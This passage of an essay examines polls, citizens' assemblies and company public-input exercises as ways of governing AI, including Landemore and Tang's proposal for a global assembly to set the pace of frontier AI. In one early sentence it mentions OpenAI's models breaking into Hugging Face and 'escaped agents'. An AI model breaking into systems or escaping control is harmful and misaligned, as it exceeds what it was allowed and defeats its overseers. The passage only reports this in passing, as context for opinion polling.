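Some respondents also form their opinions as they answer. When George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati in the 1970s whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, about a third gave an opinion, although the law did not exist. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 27% of Americans said they had never used an AI tool. An answer about "independent safety standards" from someone who has never thought about them is weak evidence of what that person would think of a particular standard.

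Some opinions about AI are stable from one poll to the next, which would be unlikely if people were inventing them on the spot. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In September, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the figure was essentially unchanged at 53%. People seem to have a settled view of how AI will affect their own lives, and news about escaped agents hardly changes it.

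A legislator can reasonably conclude from the polls that most Americans want compulsory standards and don't trust the companies to set them. But the legislator can't learn from them which tests to require or how much delay is worth accepting. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, considers polls only broad indicators of how people might judge different proposals.

### Forty residents of Snohomish County

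Citizens' assemblies are meant to find out what people think once they know more about an issue. DemocracyNext's *New Paper* counts over 1,000 assemblies and similar forums worldwide, on all subjects, and acknowledges that they are slow, expensive and hard to expand.

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held a citizens' assembly on its own use of AI in 2026. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an announcement for a public discussion of the results, says local radio had reported that some governments in Washington state were using AI without clear policies. The county then brought together 40 randomly selected residents for three weekends. They considered bias, accuracy, transparency, the environmental effects of data centres, and how AI could make county services more efficient. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, with what New America calls strong consensus.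 The residents spent over 1,000 hours on the work, or about 25 each.

Participants had 25 hours to consider the subject, far longer than anyone spends on a telephone poll. But 40 people are too few to represent the county statistically. By the formula used for polls, a random sample of 40 has a margin of error of more than 15 points, and there is a 13% chance that it includes no one from a minority that makes up 5% of the population. Organisers usually reduce this problem by balancing the group for age, sex and similar traits. They can do less about any differences between people who give up three weekends and those who decline.

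The county's question suited residents, who pay for its services and know what it is like to apply for a permit or call an emergency line. So the assembly is good evidence that ordinary people can agree on rules for AI in local government, but it provides little evidence about whether they could judge the safety of a frontier model. Its 35 recommendations are advisory, so its influence depends on how many the county carries out.

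### What changes when people deliberate

To find out whether deliberation changes minds, organisers can give assembly members the same questionnaire before and after. Ideally they also give it to a similar group that doesn't deliberate, because the news may shift opinions too. If support for a rule rises from 50% to 60% among members and from 50% to 54% in the other group, deliberation probably accounts for about six of the ten points.

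Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab surveyed participants before and after a 2023 forum on AI chatbots. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, read briefing material, talked in small online groups and questioned experts. Afterwards, they were somewhat more positive about AI. Majorities in all four countries thought chatbots should be able to use a user's past conversations, provided the user knows. The shift in attitudes may reflect better information or the choice of briefing material for an event paid for by a company that sells AI, and the questionnaires cannot distinguish between these explanations.

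In a study that Sabine van der Veer and colleagues published in 2021, two British citizens' juries compared AI systems that were accurate but could not explain their decisions with systems that were less accurate but could explain them. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. The jurors preferred accuracy for medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes. For uses outside medicine, such as screening job applicants, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy, partly because explanations help people notice bias and help rejected applicants learn what to improve.

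People with no technical training drew this sensible distinction, which concerns how much an explanation is worth, a question of value. However, the organisers had told the jurors how accurate each system was. A jury considering the release of a new frontier model would have to weigh an explanation against a failure rate that even experts don't know.

Taiwan's 2024 assembly on scam advertisements, many of them using AI-made likenesses of famous people, had a more visible effect on policy. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, has described it in several talks. The government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do, and Tang says it then chose 447 people who matched the population statistically. They met online in 44 groups of about ten. Tang says that software displayed a transcript, summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members to speak, and that a proposal went forward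 only if everyone in the group could live with it. An AI model combined these proposals into a package. Tang reports that 85% of the members agreed with the package, that the rest could live with it, and that advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year.

The rules partly explain the high level of agreement. Suppose a fifth of the population could not accept a proposal and nobody changed their mind. The chance that a table of ten would include no such person is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so most tables would have dropped the proposal before the final vote. The rules are good for finding measures that few people will fight, but they may also remove a drastic measure that most people want. The 94% decline in advertisements came after parliament had passed a law making large platforms verify their advertisers. The assembly deserves some of the credit if it helped the law to pass,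 though parliament might have acted anyway.

### Who keeps the final say at AI companies

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Participants could vote on other people's suggestions and add their own, and they produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Anthropic's researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written itself. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities.

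The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, including age and disability. This suggests that public input need not make a model worse. But the researchers decided which statements to leave out and how to word the rest. The public's model also remained an experiment, although Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights to the constitution of its commercial models.

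In the August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore complains that Anthropic proved the method worked and then did not use it. A small internal team wrote the new constitution that the company published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts and the model itself. Landemore also reports that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. The sample was large but included only people who already used Claude.

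OpenAI's record is similar. In 2023 it paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public views. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it achieved very little given the company's reach. One of the teams, led by Andrew Konya, had over 1,500 people help write guidelines on matters such as medical advice from chatbots. The process took two weeks and cost about $10,000, and at least 70% of every demographic group the team examined supported the resulting guidelines.

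In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive requests, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI's staff accepted some changes and put off or rejected others. For example, they rejected letting models write more tailored political material, because of the risk of targeting voters individually on a large scale. The company may well have been right, but the decision shows that participants could only advise it.

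All these exercises concerned how a chatbot should talk and what it should refuse. None let the public decide whether a company should train or release its next model.

### Landemore and Tang's assembly on the pace of AI

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes putting a question of that kind to a global citizens' assembly, independent of both AI companies and national governments. The essay appeared in September, soon after Amodei's call for slower development. Company leaders had agreed that they were moving too fast, yet the race went on. Landemore and Tang attribute this to a race among American companies within a larger race between the United States and China. The companies use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

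Many people describe such races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Landemore and Tang compare them instead to a stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag, which would feed them all for days, only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. They would all rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that someone else will. In AI, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

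Some invented payoffs show how the argument works. The table gives what one company gains.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The company races | 3 | 3 |

If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability q, slowing down is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3, so it should slow down only if q is above 75%. With four rivals, q is the probability that all of them slow down. If each does so with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, q is 66%, and the company should race. At 95% each, q is 81%, and it should slow down. A small increase in trust can thus lead companies to slow down without anyone forcing them to.

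Landemore and Tang think such trust needs a way to verify what each company is doing and a witness whom every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, which would help with verification. But the companies would hire these evaluators and set the limits the evaluators judged them by. A rival company would have little reason to believe the verdict, and the Chinese government would have less. Ordinary people chosen by lot from around the world would have no employer or government to please.

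Even an impartial assembly could not tell from a company's computer records whether the company was secretly training a larger model. Its members would depend on technical inspectors, whom rivals would also have to trust. The assembly could still help by choosing the inspectors and setting the limits they enforce, since the companies' own arrangements are hard to believe because the companies do both themselves.

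The argument also depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 5 to a company whose rival had slowed down, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and proof that the rival had slowed down would only make racing more attractive. A government that expects advanced AI to bring a lasting military advantage may see the payoffs that way. According to Ortutay and Sanders, President Trump has resisted a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. He could prefer that both countries slow down but fear that China wouldn't, or he could want to win. A witness who could confirm that China had slowed down would help only in the first case.

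### Speed, briefings and power

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for governing AI through citizens' assemblies in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way*. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, described a global assembly that was then being set up and was due to begin with climate change. The Citizens' Track on AI, an alliance of campaigners, wants to make such deliberation part of international negotiations.

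The most obvious objection to assemblies is that they are slow. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, with 150 members, took about nine months. At METR's latest doubling time, AI models' time horizons would grow nearly sixfold in that period. Landemore agrees that assemblies are slow, and in the August essay she suggests starting with the quickest methods. Chatbots could question hundreds of millions of users and produce a draft set of principles within months. Live online discussions would then improve the draft, and national assemblies leading up to a global one could later amend or replace it.

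*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, deals with the problem by dividing the work. An assembly would decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency, and would review their conduct afterwards. Experts would diagnose incidents and officials would respond to them. Non-experts can judge the questions left to the assembly, and a rule about acceptable risk goes out of date more slowly than a test result. The assembly would be less suited to the role of witness, because a witness has to be watching when a company breaks its promise, and an assembly that meets for a few weekends would need a permanent inspectorate to do that.

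Whoever chooses the experts who brief an assembly can influence its conclusions, even if everything the experts say is true. Members who first see METR's chart of time horizons might think a slowdown is urgent, while members who first see Epoch AI's finding that no model met its standard for employees might see no hurry. Organisers can reduce this influence by having opposing sides approve the briefing material, publishing all of it and letting members call their own witnesses. These precautions are harder to apply to AI than to most subjects because so many of the people who know frontier models work for the companies that build them.

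Organisers also set the question. Snohomish County asked how its government should use AI, which invites better rules more than a decision to do without it. Asking "How fast should frontier AI develop?" similarly presupposes that it should. If chatbots run the consultation, the companies that made them become organisers too. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with a values survey of 88 countries. The models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society in the survey. A summary written by such a model could leave out views that a global assembly is meant to include.

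Finally, an assembly cannot enforce its recommendations. In *Interview with Polly Curtis (2025)*, Tang says that someone in power must promise beforehand to respond to the result, whatever it is. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* similarly warns that online consultations in the United States and Singapore can attract many participants and change very little. Even a promise may not be enough. President Macron said he would pass on the French convention's proposals "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them, and the members later rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

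Ireland had more success by letting voters make the final decision. After an assembly recommended legalising abortion, the government held a referendum in 2018, and 66% voted to remove the constitutional ban. Yet in 2024 Irish voters rejected two amendments based on another assembly's work, though the government had changed the wording. The public does not always accept what a small group concludes after careful study. A global assembly's advice could not be put to a referendum, because there is no global electorate.

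Landemore expects a global constitution for AI to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to supplies of chips. But only governments and companies can withhold those things, and they are the parties the assembly is supposed to restrain. An assembly without power might be enough to reassure them if they all want to slow down and only distrust one another, but if one of them would rather get ahead, someone has to be willing to impose the penalty.
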